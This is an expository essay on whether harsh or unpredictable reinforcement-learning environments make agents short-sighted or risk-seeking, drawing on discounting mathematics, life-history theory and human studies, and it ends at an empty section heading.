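# Do harsh and unpredictable training environments make AI agents short-sighted and risk-seeking?

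## What harshness, unpredictability, patience and risk mean for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Whoever builds the environment decides how often a run ends early, how rich the rewards are, and how much they depend on chance. Similar conditions seem to shape temperament in living creatures. *Cognition in harsh and unpredictable environments* (Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Nettle, 2016) reviewed evidence that people in harsh and unpredictable surroundings prefer immediate rewards and act more impulsively. Many readers of life-history theory, the branch of evolutionary biology behind this work, also expect such people to take more risks.

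Whether artificial agents respond in the same way matters to anyone who designs their training. A developer who ends every run at the first mistake to save computing time makes the agent's future less certain. Suppose the agent then learns to take whatever reward is nearest. There is little to fix if this habit disappears once runs stop ending early, but if it persists, the agent will pass up larger rewards even where waiting is safe. The prediction also includes risk-seeking. An agent can be patient and risk-seeking, or impatient and cautious, so each trait needs its own evidence.

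### States, actions and the return

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto explain it with a foraging bird in *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods*. The bird's state is its energy reserve, and its action each day is a choice of where to feed. The richest places attract the most predators. A transition function gives the probability of each possible reserve tomorrow, given today's reserve and the chosen place. A reward function gives the immediate payoff, which here is survival for another day. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as feeding in the dangerous place only when reserves are low. An episode is one run from a starting state to a terminal state, after which the agent receives no further reward.

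The agent tries to maximise the return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward of 10 that arrives after two steps contributes 8.1 to the return if γ is 0.9, and 4.9 if γ is 0.7. An agent that could have 6 immediately should therefore wait for the 10 if γ is 0.9, but take the 6 if γ is 0.7. The planning horizon, the number of steps ahead at which rewards still matter, is roughly 1/(1−γ), which is 10 steps for a γ of 0.9 and 100 steps for 0.99.

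The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards. Agents usually have to estimate it from experience. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, in which the agent keeps an estimate for each pair of state and action. After every step, the agent moves the estimate for the action it just took part of the way towards a target, which is the reward it received plus γ times the best estimate at the next state. If the current estimate is 4, the reward is 0, the best next estimate is 10 and γ is 0.9, the target is 9, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate a tenth of the way there, to 4.5.

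Changing γ alone can change which policy is best, sometimes in an unexpected direction. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a choice between a left branch with an immediate reward of 10 and a right branch with rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A very short-sighted agent and a very far-sighted one therefore both go left, the first because it barely counts the 50 and the second because it also counts the loss that follows.

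According to the textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a γ below 1 keeps the return finite in tasks that never end and also represents the assumption that the interaction has a 1−γ chance of ending at the next step. In practice, researchers mostly choose γ for computational convenience, as Tannira and Bettencourt note in *Why wait?* (2026).

### One environment, made worse in five ways

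"Harsh" and "unpredictable" are loosely defined even in the field that made them popular. Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Nettle define harshness as the rate of death and illness from causes the individual cannot control. They define unpredictability in two ways: the spread of possible outcomes around a given average level of harshness, and changes in that average across time and space. In *Theory and measurement of environmental unpredictability*, Young, Frankenhuis and Ellis (2020) complained that the definitions in use were too imprecise to put into statistical terms. Measurement has remained inconsistent since then. *Hidden dynamics of economic hardship*, an article on child development, cites a review in which 21 studies published since 2020 used 15 different measures.

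These terms can be defined exactly for an artificial agent. Harshness means either a low average reward or a high average hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance at each step that the episode ends and the agent can get no more reward. Unpredictability covers noise (random scatter around fixed probabilities), volatility (change in the probabilities themselves) and uncertainty about the hazard. In a toy environment that distinguishes these meanings, the agent can take a reward of 6 now or wait two steps for 10. Its discount factor, γ, is 1, so it does not discount later rewards.

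| Change | What the agent faces | Average payoff from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 now, or 10 after two steps | 10 | Wait |
| Low average reward | 3 now, or 5 after two steps | 5 | Wait |
| High hazard rate | A 25% chance per step that the episode ends | 10 × 0.75² ≈ 5.6 | Take the 6 |
| Noise | The later reward is 0 or 20, with equal odds | 10 | Wait |
| Volatility | The later reward is 16 for many episodes, then 4 for as many | 16, then 4 | Wait, then take the 6 |
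| Uncertain hazard | The hazard is 0% in half of the episodes and 50% in the rest, with no sign of which | (10 + 2.5) / 2 ≈ 6.3 | Wait |

Lowering rewards by halving them all does not change this agent's patience, because the options keep the same ranking. Subtracting 3 from each reward would instead turn 6 and 10 into 3 and 7, and the agent would then tolerate heavier discounting before it gave up on the larger reward. Scarcity can still make the agent less patient if it has a budget, a stock of resources that ends the episode when it runs out, because low rewards then also raise the hazard rate.

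The last row fits the popular prediction poorly. The average hazard is 25%, the same as in the row where the agent takes the 6, but waiting is now the better choice because the hazard varies between episodes. An agent that waits gets the full 10 in the safe episodes, which more than makes up for the dangerous ones. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains that value declines exponentially with delay when the hazard is constant, and follows a flatter, roughly hyperbolic curve when the hazard is uncertain. So an experimenter who raises harshness and unpredictability together may be pushing patience in opposite directions.

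Some simulations vary harshness and unpredictability separately. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (2024) simulated learners that evolved while choosing between two options. The options gave rewards 5% and 55% of the time in a poor environment, 25% and 75% in a medium one, and 45% and 95% in a rich one. The gap was always 50 percentage points, so only the average reward changed. A separate set of environments added volatility by having the better and worse options swap places.

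Noise and volatility need the most care, because both scatter the outcomes an agent sees. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning*, start from the Kalman filter, a formula for the statistically best way to track a changing quantity. Its learning rate is

α = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

where w is the learner's present uncertainty, v the volatility and s the variance of the noise. With w = 1, v = 0.5 and s = 1, the learner should move 60% of the way towards each new outcome. Tripling the noise lowers that to 33%. Tripling the volatility instead raises it to 71%. A learner can tell the two apart only through the order of outcomes: under volatility successive outcomes resemble each other more, under noise less.

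People can tell change from noise on average, with many exceptions. In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) had 2,532 online participants catch coins dropped by a hidden, moving bird. Participants learned faster in volatile blocks and slower in noisy ones, but Fang and Piray classed 349 of them as treating noise as change and 315 as treating change as noise. In the experiment in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, volatility raised the learning rate, but noise had no overall effect on it. A designer who adds pure noise to an environment therefore cannot assume that a learner will treat it as noise.

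### What "short-sighted" and "risk-seeking" can mean

An engineer can make an agent short-sighted by setting its discount factor, γ, to 0.6. The agent then values a reward of 10 two steps away at 3.6, so it takes an immediate reward of 6 instead, even in a completely safe environment. This short-sightedness is part of the objective its designer specified.

An agent with a γ of 1 makes the same choice in the toy environment with a 25% hazard. Its objective does not discount future rewards, but its policy is optimal because the future reward often fails to arrive. Similarly, Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Nettle argue that a present-orientation may be adaptive for people where future rewards are less likely to materialise. By "adaptive" they mean good for reproductive success, not for health or happiness.

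A lasting disposition is a tendency that an agent acquires in training and keeps in different conditions. We can test for one by removing the hazard and seeing whether the agent still takes the 6. The evidence on animals and humans points to a mixture of lasting effects and responses to the moment. Frankenhuis and colleagues describe starlings that were more impulsive if they had suffered more developmental stress and, independently, if they currently weighed less. They also describe a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. Four- and five-year-olds waited less time after the experimenter had proved subtly unreliable, and the effect was large compared with the differences among children in the control group. This looks far more like a judgement about the experimenter than a fixed trait.

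A policy can also make behaviour depend on cues. Some water fleas grow armour only when they detect predators, and Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto use them to illustrate inherited instructions of this kind. An artificial agent might likewise learn to take immediate rewards when it sees signs of danger and to wait otherwise. It would look impatient throughout a dangerous training run, but would become patient without further learning once it left for a setting without those signs.

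An agent is risk-seeking if it prefers the more variable of two options with the same average reward, risk-averse if it prefers the less variable one, and risk-neutral if it is indifferent. A designer can build such a preference into the objective by applying a curved function to the rewards. Circumstances can also make gambling optimal for an agent without a preference for risk. Suppose the episode ends unless the agent collects at least 10 today, and it can choose between a sure 6 and an even chance of 12 or nothing. Both options average 6, but taking the sure 6 ends the episode, so an agent with anything to gain tomorrow should gamble. The agent has a lasting disposition to seek risk only if it still favours such gambles after the threshold is removed.

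In ordinary speech, "risky behaviour" often means dangerous behaviour, which is easily confused with risk-seeking. Risk-seeking is a liking for variability. Crime and unprotected sex carry a possible immediate benefit and a possible harm, much of it delayed, and someone who heavily discounts the future will accept that trade even if they don't like variability. Frankenhuis and colleagues report that time preference statistically accounts for part of the link between adversity and risky behaviour, which is a reason to doubt that a rise in dangerous behaviour shows risk-seeking.

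### Measuring both from behaviour

The standard test of patience offers a smaller reward sooner or a larger one later, and varies the amounts until the agent is indifferent. Suppose it is indifferent between 6 now and 10 after five steps. An exponential curve, which multiplies value by the same factor at each step, gives a factor of about 0.90. A hyperbolic curve, in which value equals the reward divided by 1 + kD for a delay of D steps, gives a k of about 0.13. Both curves fit this result perfectly, but at a delay of twenty steps the exponential curve values the 10 at 1.3 and the hyperbolic curve values it at 2.7. The tester therefore needs results at several delays to distinguish the curves. The fitted curve describes the agent's effective discounting, which may differ from the γ in its objective.

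The usual measure of risk attitude is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the agent values the same as a gamble. An even chance of 4 or 16 averages 10. An agent is risk-averse if its certainty equivalent for this gamble is below 10, such as 8, and risk-seeking if it is above 10, such as 12. If the agent maximises the average of a utility function u, the certainty equivalent is u⁻¹(E[u]), which is 8 here when u is logarithmic.

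These two measurements affect each other. In the patience test above, the factor of 0.90 assumes that 10 is worth 10/6 as much as 6. For an agent with square-root utility, the gap is smaller, and the same choice implies a factor of 0.95, about half as much discounting per step. The difference can be just as large in real data. *Association between time preference, present-bias and physical activity* estimated a discount rate of 0.53 assuming risk neutrality and 0.29 allowing for risk aversion, from the same people's choices.

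Variability in rewards can also make a risk-averse agent look impatient. Tannira and Bettencourt consider a reward that grows at an average rate g while the agent waits, with random fluctuations of size σ. An agent with relative risk aversion η acts as though the growth rate were g − ησ²/2. With growth of 5% per step, σ of 0.2 and η of 2, the effective rate drops to 1%, and even mild discounting is enough to make the agent take the reward early.

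Gambles that teach the agent something are another trap. Tannira and Bettencourt analyse a choice between a safe option with a known payoff and an untried one that always pays 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. One try reveals which. If the untried option has a 20% chance of being good, a risk-neutral agent with a γ of 0.9 should try it unless the safe option pays more than 0.71 per step. With a γ of 0.5, the limit is 0.33. If the safe option pays 0.5, the patient agent therefore tries the unknown option and the impatient one doesn't, although both are risk-neutral. To separate risk attitude from patience, a test needs gambles with known odds that the agent cannot learn from.

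To show that a disposition lasts, one must test the agent outside its training conditions. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) describes a test of this kind. An agent chooses one of several paths, where path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i. The researchers trained it with discounted rewards and no hazard, then tested it where an unseen hazard could end the walk at any step. With a fixed discount factor γ of 0.99, the best path is the seventh, which takes 49 steps. At 0.9 it is the second, which takes 4 steps, and without discounting it is always the longest. Discounting in training protected the agent against the hazard in the test. To find out whether a hazard in training makes an agent lastingly impatient, one would run the reverse experiment, with the hazard present in training and absent in the test.

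### Heavy discounting or low expectations?

An agent may take an early reward instead of waiting for a later one because it discounts future rewards heavily, or because it has learned a low estimate of the probability that the later reward will come. The formula for value multiplies the expected future reward by the discount factor, γ, and only the product affects the choice. Burk and Averbeck (2023), in *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies*, call a misjudged transition probability "mathematically indistinguishable" from a change in the discount factor.

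Suppose one agent, Hasty, has a γ of 0.6 and expects each step towards a delayed reward to succeed with probability 0.99. Another, Wary, has a γ of 0.99 and expects each step to succeed with probability 0.6. Both multiply the value of a delayed reward by 0.594 per step, so both value 10 after three steps at about 2.1. Both would take 3 now over the delayed 10, but would wait if offered only 2 now. As long as their expectations stay fixed, they will make the same choices whatever the amounts and delays.

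Suppose both agents move to an environment where each step succeeds with probability 0.99. Once they have learned this probability, Hasty still values the delayed 10 at 2.1, while Wary values it at 9.4 and waits.

Burk and Averbeck's simulations show that counting delayed choices can be a badly misleading measure of an agent's patience. They made a patient agent, with a γ of 0.99, expect each step to succeed only 55% of the time when the true rate was 99%. It chose the larger, later reward in only about 30% of trials. When they reversed the two rates, the agent, with the same γ, chose the later reward every time and earned less than an impatient agent with a γ of 0.6.

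In general, behaviour alone does not reveal an agent's discount factor, rewards and beliefs. Rawat and Rust calculate that with 10 states and 2 actions, an agent's policy consists of 10 independent numbers, while the discount factor, rewards and transition beliefs behind it amount to 211. For agents that choose with some randomness, they also give a deliberately silly solution in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. That reward reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly at any discount factor, including zero, so even a far-sighted planner can look like an agent that cares only about immediate reward. Assuming the wrong form of discounting adds further errors. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that two reward functions can be impossible to tell apart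 under one discount function and still lead to different policies under another.

Extra information can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. A theorem in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant from behaviour in two environments, provided their transitions or discount rates differ suitably and the observer knows them. If the reward is known, an observer can instead infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis players in which researchers assumed the reward was winning the game and then inferred what servers believed about their chances. Researchers can also ask people about their beliefs directly. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* treats the subjective probability of receiving a delayed reward as a quantity to measure separately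 from any dislike of waiting.

Unlike economists, people who build training environments wrote the reward function, chose γ and know the true hazard. But they don't know what the agent has learned to expect. This matters most when training has stopped and the agent can no longer learn. If Wary cannot update, and nothing it observes signals that the danger has passed, it will keep taking the 3 in the safe environment, just as Hasty does. Wary then has a lasting disposition to act impatiently, but this disposition comes from an outdated expectation, and further training on safe episodes could remove it. The same training would not make Hasty more patient, because its impatience comes from its γ, which the designer would have to change.

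## What life-history theory predicts, and what its formal models find

Biologists developed life-history theory to explain why species grow, breed and age at such different speeds. A mouse can breed at two months old and rarely lives three years, while an elephant may not have its first calf until its teens. An animal has limited energy, so it cannot use the same energy to produce offspring, grow and repair its body. Natural selection should favour the division of energy that leaves the most descendants in the species' environment. A "fast" life history combines early maturity, many offspring and little repair, and a "slow" one has the opposite traits.

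Researchers extended life-history theory to patience by analogy. *Differential Effects of Fundamental and Longitudinal Life History Trade-Offs on Delay Discounting* likens growth and upkeep to saving, and reproduction to spending. If danger makes the body a poor investment, it might do the same to any other investment with delayed returns.

### From species to individuals

Nettle and Frankenhuis (2020), in *Life-history theory in psychology and evolutionary biology*, argue that psychologists and evolutionary biologists now run separate research programmes that are both called life-history theory. Biologists use the theory to explain how selection changes the average member of a population over many generations. Their version makes no general prediction that an individual will breed early because its own childhood was dangerous, but psychologists use the theory mainly for claims of that kind.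 All 20 of the recent psychology papers they sampled placed individuals on a scale from fast to slow, while only 2 of 20 papers on other species mentioned such a scale. The psychologists' scale also covers traits that the biologists' scale never includes, among them attitudes to risk, the ability to wait, optimism and religiosity.

The ecologist Eric Pianka drew up an influential early list of traits that should occur together in organisms that reproduce fast or slowly. According to Nettle and Frankenhuis, he made it as an illustration for an undergraduate class and did not base it on a formal model. Biologists later largely abandoned the framework it belonged to. So there is no strong theoretical reason to expect impatience and risk-seeking to occur together.

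The psychological version took its current form in 2009, when Ellis, Figueredo, Brumbach and Schlomer proposed that harshness and unpredictability in childhood have separate effects on adult strategies. On harshness, Frankenhuis and colleagues reason that the shorter the reproductive life someone can expect, the more they gain by maturing and reproducing early, even if their health suffers. They expect people in surroundings that are both harsh and unpredictable to become vigilant, react quickly with little deliberation, and discount the future steeply.

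Many psychologists think unpredictability matters more than harshness. Martinez, Hasty and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptions of childhood unpredictability, delay discounting, risk-taking, and adult externalizing behaviors*, explain that people can learn to cope with steady hardship but find it harder to prepare for hardship that comes and goes. They also argue for risk-taking on the grounds that someone who always plays safe may never gain enough, soon enough, to compete for a mate. This argument depends on having to reach a threshold, so it doesn't apply where a small gain is worth having in its own right.

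Frankenhuis and colleagues argue that childhood matters to adults because experience carries information. A child who often sees violence learns that the world is dangerous now, and if conditions persist, it will probably be dangerous later too. The argument therefore depends on how persistent conditions are. If danger in one year has a correlation of 0.99 with danger in the next, and the correlation decays steadily over time, it is still 0.82 after twenty years. If the year-to-year correlation is 0.9, it falls to only 0.12 after twenty years, and an adult who still relied on childhood lessons would be using badly outdated information. Early experience can also have lasting effects without predicting anything about the outside world. For example, malnutrition in childhood may damage health for life.

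Psychologists disagree about the form such an effect should take. Nettle and Frankenhuis found that some papers take the theory to predict an immediate response to present danger, others that childhood fixes the trait permanently, and others that childhood determines how strongly a person responds to danger later. In an artificial agent, the first would be a temporary change in behaviour, the second a lasting disposition, and the third a policy that depends on cues. The theory can't be tested on agents until someone specifies which of these it predicts.

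### Why a higher death rate need not favour fast lives

The idea that danger favours fast living, which goes back to George C. Williams in 1957, is wrong as a general claim. Williams reasoned that if most animals die young from causes they can't avoid, building a body to last is wasted effort. This seems so obviously right that Nettle, handling a mathematical paper on the point as an editor, privately felt that the equations should be rewritten until the effect appeared (*Live fast and die young (maybe)*, 2022).

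A toy case shows why counting lifetime offspring can mislead. Early breeders have three offspring at age one, Late breeders have six at age two, and both die after breeding. If 80% of animals survive each year, an Early breeder leaves 2.4 offspring on average and a Late breeder leaves 6 × 0.8² = 3.84, so waiting looks better. But the Early lineage multiplies by 2.4 every year, while the Late lineage multiplies by 3.84 every two years, or only 1.96 a year, so Early breeders take over. If survival falls to 40%, both yearly figures halve, to 1.2 and 0.98, and the ranking is unchanged.

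This holds for any pattern of breeding. The growth rate r of a lineage solves the equation

Σ e^(−rx) l(x) m(x) = 1

where l(x) is the chance of surviving to age x and m(x) is the number of offspring at that age. An extra death rate c at every age multiplies l(x) by e^(−cx). The growth rate then falls by exactly c, and the weight e^(−rx) l(x) on offspring at each age stays as it was. Safety makes an animal more likely to reach its second year, but it also makes the population grow faster, and in a growing population late offspring count for less. The two effects cancel.

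No population grows forever, and the result depends on what stops the growth. In the toy case, if crowding reduces everyone's births by the same proportion, selection favours the individuals that leave the most offspring over a lifetime, and Williams's pattern appears.

| What limits the population | Winner when 80% survive each year | Winner when 40% survive each year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Early | Early |
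| Crowding reduces births | Late | Early |
| Crowding kills animals of all ages equally | Early | Early |

In the last row, extra deaths from predators thin the population, so fewer animals die from crowding. Total survival returns to its previous level, and neither strategy gains an advantage.

Dańko, Burger and Kozłowski (2017), in *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories*, found the same dependence in a more detailed model, in which animals divide energy between growth, repair and reproduction. They raised the death rate equally at all ages and looked for the strategy that no rival could displace. When crowding reduced fertility, a higher death rate led to earlier maturity and less repair. When crowding killed all ages equally, a higher death rate had no effect. When crowding slowed the rate at which animals gained energy, a higher death rate led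 to less repair but later maturity, because the survivors had more food and could benefit from growing larger. When crowding mainly killed the old, a higher death rate led to later maturity and more repair, the reverse of Williams's prediction on both counts. Guppies provide a real case that resembles this last result, as those from waters with many predators lived and reproduced for longer than those from safer waters.

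In *Extrinsic mortality and senescence*, De Vries, Galipaud and Kokko examined ten ways crowding might limit a population. According to Nettle's summary, lower mortality favoured slower lives in some cases, favoured faster lives in others, and made no difference in the rest. Across species, though, high mortality does tend to go with fast lives. Nettle concludes that biologists can use this pattern to identify which models fit nature, most likely those in which crowding affects the young or fertility. Because the pattern is an empirical finding about animal populations, theory alone does not justify extending it to a new kind of learner, such as an AI agent.

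A reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the expected return of a single agent, and that return doesn't depend on how fast a lineage grows. So a hazard reduces the value of waiting, as it did in the toy environment with rewards of 6 and 10, without the cancellation that occurs in animal lineages. Williams's intuition is therefore a good guide to this kind of training, although it is a poor guide to evolution. Population growth would matter again only if designers let agents copy themselves at their own pace.

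### When impulsive behaviour pays

Models of evolving populations deal with when to breed, and separate models deal with whether an individual should take a quick reward. Much of the confusion about the second question comes from the word "impulsive", which covers two habits. Information impulsivity means acting without finding out the consequences, and temporal impulsivity means choosing sooner outcomes over later ones. A job seeker shows the first by accepting an offer without asking about the pay, and the second by studying an offer carefully and then taking it because they don't want to wait for a better one. Van Baal, Hohwy and colleagues, in *Fenneman, Frankenhuis, and Todd's (2022) review of formal impulsivity models*, add the case of a person who shows only temporal impulsivity, deciding to spend their retirement savings now after many calculations and talks with financial advisers.

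*Is impulsive behavior adaptive in harsh and unpredictable environments?* (2020) models information impulsivity, which means acting without information. Harshness in the model is either a low average level of resources, such as food, or a high average level of harm from outside events, such as random attacks. Unpredictability is variation in resources, variation in harmful events, or the chance that a resource disappears before the individual can take it. Acting without information tends to be adaptive when resources are likely to disappear in this way. It can also be adaptive when resources are very poor or very good, but is less likely to be when they are middling. Harmful outside events, the model's closest match to the popular idea of a dangerous world, make little difference.

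The result for middling resources arises because checking an item is worthwhile only when it has a fair chance of changing the decision. Suppose an item is worth either 10 or −10, and checking which reduces the payoff by 2. If 90% of items are good, taking one unseen yields 8 on average, while checking first yields 7. If only 10% are good, it is best to skip the item without checking. If half are good, taking one unseen yields 0 on average, while checking first yields 3.

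*In which environments is impulsive behavior adaptive?* (Fenneman, Frankenhuis and Todd, 2022) brings together results from 30 models in psychology, biology, economics and management.

| Condition | Acting without information | Taking the sooner reward |
|---|---|---|
| Close to a critical threshold, such as bankruptcy | Pays | Pays |
| Frequent interruptions | Pays | Pays |
| Predictable resources | Pays | Pays |
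| Scarce resources | Depends on the type and degree of scarcity | Depends on the type and degree of scarcity |
| Surroundings that never change | Pays | Pays |
| Surroundings that change very often | Pays | No general result |
| Surroundings that change at a moderate rate | Does not pay | No general result |
| Local patches of resources are alike | Pays | No general result |
| Local patches of resources differ | No general result | Pays |

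Only part of this table supports the popular prediction. Interruptions and being close to ruin make impulsive behaviour worthwhile, as predicted, but so do predictable resources and stable surroundings, which are supposed to make people patient. The result for predictable resources makes sense for information impulsivity, because someone who already knows what they will get gains little by checking. Scarcity has no consistent effect in either direction.

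### Is the death rate large enough to matter?

Even where a higher death rate should make people impatient, the effect may be far too small to explain how impatient they are. Mell, Baumard and André (2019), in *Time is money*, repeat an objection that Riis-Vestergaard and Haushofer raised using a survey of 53 countries. People in the survey discounted rewards by 46% over one year, but the average risk of dying in that year was only 0.148%. If death were the only reason to discount, a reward of $100 due in a year would be worth about $99.85 today, and people valued it at about $54. Even in a neighbourhood with ten times the average death rate, the risk of dying would explain discounting of only about 1.5%. It could explain the whole 46% only if people believed they had close to an even chance of dying within the year.

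Defenders of the theory can reply that death is only one way to lose a future reward. Someone may break a promise to provide it, or a rival may take it first. These risks may well be higher in poor neighbourhoods, and they could be many times larger than the risk of death. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on risks that hardly anyone has measured, whereas anyone can look up death rates.

Mell and colleagues offer a different answer, in which people lose out by waiting even if the reward is certain to arrive. A person who receives money now might repair a bicycle, reach better-paid work and earn more every week from then on. If the money comes a year later, they lose a year of those extra earnings. In the model, individuals hold a stock of capital w, which includes their own bodies, and produce resources at a rate p(w). Each extra unit of capital adds less to production than the one before.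 If the death rate is a constant m, the equations imply that a growing individual should discount at the rate p′(w), the extra production from one more unit of capital. Growth stops when p′(w) has fallen to m, and the discount rate equals the death rate only from then on.

If p(w) = 2√w, then p′(w) = 1/√w, and an individual with 4 units of capital should discount at a rate of 50% a year, while one with 100 units should discount at 10%. Both face the same dangers, but the poorer one is less patient because a little more capital would help them more.

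Because extra capital brings diminishing returns, Mell and colleagues conclude that people with little of it should be less patient, as popularly predicted, but more averse to risk rather than less. Their model also distinguishes two kinds of poverty. Someone who starts with very little in a place where investment can improve their situation should be impatient, but someone in a place where nothing they do will improve it loses little by waiting and should be more patient than people elsewhere. Both places would count as harsh in most psychological studies.

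Whether this applies to artificial agents depends on the environment. In a game where early resources buy tools or workers, an agent that waits for a reward loses the chance to invest it sooner. In most simple training tasks, a reward only adds to a score and can't be invested, so waiting doesn't have this disadvantage.

### What studies of people have found

Most of the human evidence is correlational. In the review by Frankenhuis and colleagues, people who had lost more close friends and relatives discounted future money more steeply and had children earlier, and young people from Brazilian favelas discounted more than university students from richer neighbourhoods. These associations can't show that hardship causes impatience, because impulsive people may also end up in harder circumstances. Animal experiments provide better evidence of causation, but they don't always measure impatience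 or a preference for variable rewards. For example, rat pups separated from their mothers became bolder adolescents, but boldness is a different trait.

A well-known 2013 experiment by Griskevicius and colleagues seemed to support both halves of the prediction. Half of the participants saw pictures of an economic recession and half saw pictures of nature. They then chose between smaller, sooner and larger, later rewards, and between sure amounts and gambles. After the recession pictures, people from poorer families were more impatient and took more risks than people from richer families. After the nature pictures, there was no such difference. If the result is sound, childhood poverty changed how people responded to bad news but did not make them impatient in general, which corresponds to a policy that depends on cues.

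Later attempts to find the effect on risk have failed, including two that *Harshness and unpredictability during childhood* (2025) summarises. In 2017, Pepper and colleagues repeated a related experiment by Griskevicius's group that used reminders of death, but did not find that the reminders' effect depended on childhood background. In 2018, Amir and colleagues found that people from deprived backgrounds were risk-averse whether or not they had seen such reminders, as Mell and colleagues would predict.

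Martinez and colleagues measured impatience and risk-taking separately. Participants rated how unpredictable their lives had been up to the age of 10, using statements such as not knowing whether their parents would collect them from school. They also rated how poor their families had been. They then made five choices, each adjusted to their previous answer, which gave an estimate of how steeply they discounted future rewards. The correlation between unpredictability and discounting was 0.18 in both samples, one of 181 students and the other of 332 online workers. The correlations for poverty were 0.11 and 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. The link with unpredictability remained after adjustment for income, age, sex and ethnicity.

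A correlation of 0.18 means that differences in reported unpredictability account for about 3% of the variation in discounting. People also rated their childhoods from memory, and their present mood may have affected the ratings. Still, the result appeared in two samples, the second with a preregistered plan, which is better evidence than most in this field. The result also fits the toy environment, where reducing all rewards by the same proportion left patience unchanged.

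The same participants showed no link between childhood unpredictability and risk-taking on two standard laboratory tasks, and a further sample showed no link on one of them. Yet in a separate group of 643 people, those who reported unpredictable childhoods also reported more aggression, substance use and poor self-control. One would expect these results if people behaved dangerously because they discounted the later harms, without any liking for variability.

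The 2025 study, which tested 368 people in Chile, used one of the same tasks. Participants inflate a simulated balloon, earning a little with each pump, and lose what they have earned on that balloon if it bursts. Neither childhood poverty nor unpredictability predicted how much they inflated the balloons (the estimated effects were 0.02 and −0.05 standard deviations). Subgroup results were inconsistent. Among women tested in the laboratory, poverty was associated with more risk-taking and unpredictability with less. Being in a committed relationship changed the effect of unpredictability in opposite directions in the classroom and laboratory samples. With so many comparisons, some of these results are probably due to chance.

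The balloon task is an imperfect test of risk attitude. In the Chilean version, a balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from 1 to 128, so stopping at 64 gave the highest average earnings. Women averaged about 37 pumps and men about 43, so a higher score almost always meant less caution rather than risk-seeking. Participants also had to learn the odds from bursts, so the score mixes their attitude to risk with how quickly they learned and what they expected beforehand. Null results on such a task are weaker evidence than null results on gambles with stated odds.

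In *Can impulsivity evolve in response to childhood environmental harshness?* (2022), Kometani and Ohtsubo used stated odds and also asked the more basic question of whether impulsivity is an evolved response to a harsh childhood. If it is, it should benefit people who had one and harm people who did not. They compare this to a barnacle that grows a bent shell when predatory snails are nearby. The bent shell resists attack but reduces fertility, so it is worth growing only when there are snails. To look for the same reversal in people, they surveyed 692 Japanese adults aged 40 to 45 and used five rough indicators of evolutionary success: number of children, ever having married, income, perceived social status and life satisfaction.

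The crossover did not appear for any measure of impulsivity. Steep discounting made no reliable difference to success in either group. Willingness to gamble was associated with more children and higher income among people from *better-off* families, for whom the theory predicts it should be harmful. People who described themselves as having a fast strategy did worse on every indicator, whatever their childhood. Childhood wealth also had almost no correlation with discounting (−0.06) or risk-taking (0.01), so the survey did not reproduce the association on which the argument is based.

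These data don't directly support the claim that adult impatience is a useful adaptation to childhood poverty, but there are reasons to interpret them cautiously. Contraception has weakened the connection between success and number of children, and a response could have evolved because it helped people in the distant past even if it doesn't help anyone in modern Japan. The sample is also unusual, because 3,446 of the 4,579 people recruited failed strict attention checks, which may have removed many of the most impulsive.

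There is some evidence for a sensitive period early in life. *Evolution, stress, and sensitive periods* (2012) compares harshness and unpredictability before age 5 with the same conditions from ages 6 to 16, using data from a long-running study in Minnesota. Martinez and colleagues later analysed the same study and found that family disruption before age 5 was more strongly linked to aggression and similar behaviour than later disruption was. Childhood poverty had no such link. These outcomes are again kinds of dangerous behaviour, so they don't show whether early disruption affected patience, attitude to risk or something else.

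### Predictions to test on artificial agents

The models and human studies suggest several predictions that an experiment on trained agents could contradict. In each prediction, the agent's discount factor, γ, is 1 unless a designer has reason to set it lower.

1. An agent trained with a constant hazard rate should discount by about that rate per step. With a hazard of 2%, its effective discount factor should be about 0.98, and if it is 0.8, the hazard explains only a small part of its impatience.
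2. Halving every reward should not change patience if the agent has no budget and cannot invest what it collects. If it can invest, with diminishing returns, an agent with a small stock should be both less patient and more risk-averse than one with a large stock.
3. A chance that the delayed reward disappears should make the agent take sooner rewards and gather less information. Noise in the size of the delayed reward, with the same average, should not make a risk-neutral agent less patient.
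4. As volatility increases from zero, the agent should at first gather more information before acting, and then less once conditions change too fast for information to stay useful.
5. If harsh training produces a taste for risk, the agent should prefer the more variable of two gambles with known odds and equal averages, in a test with no threshold to reach and no danger of ruin. The popular version of the theory predicts this preference, while the model of waiting costs predicts the opposite.
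6. If early experience has special weight, the order of training should matter. Of two agents given the same dangerous and safe episodes in opposite orders, the one that met danger first should be less patient in a later test without hazard. An agent that mostly reflects its recent experience would show the reverse.

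## How a chance of early termination acts as a discount rate

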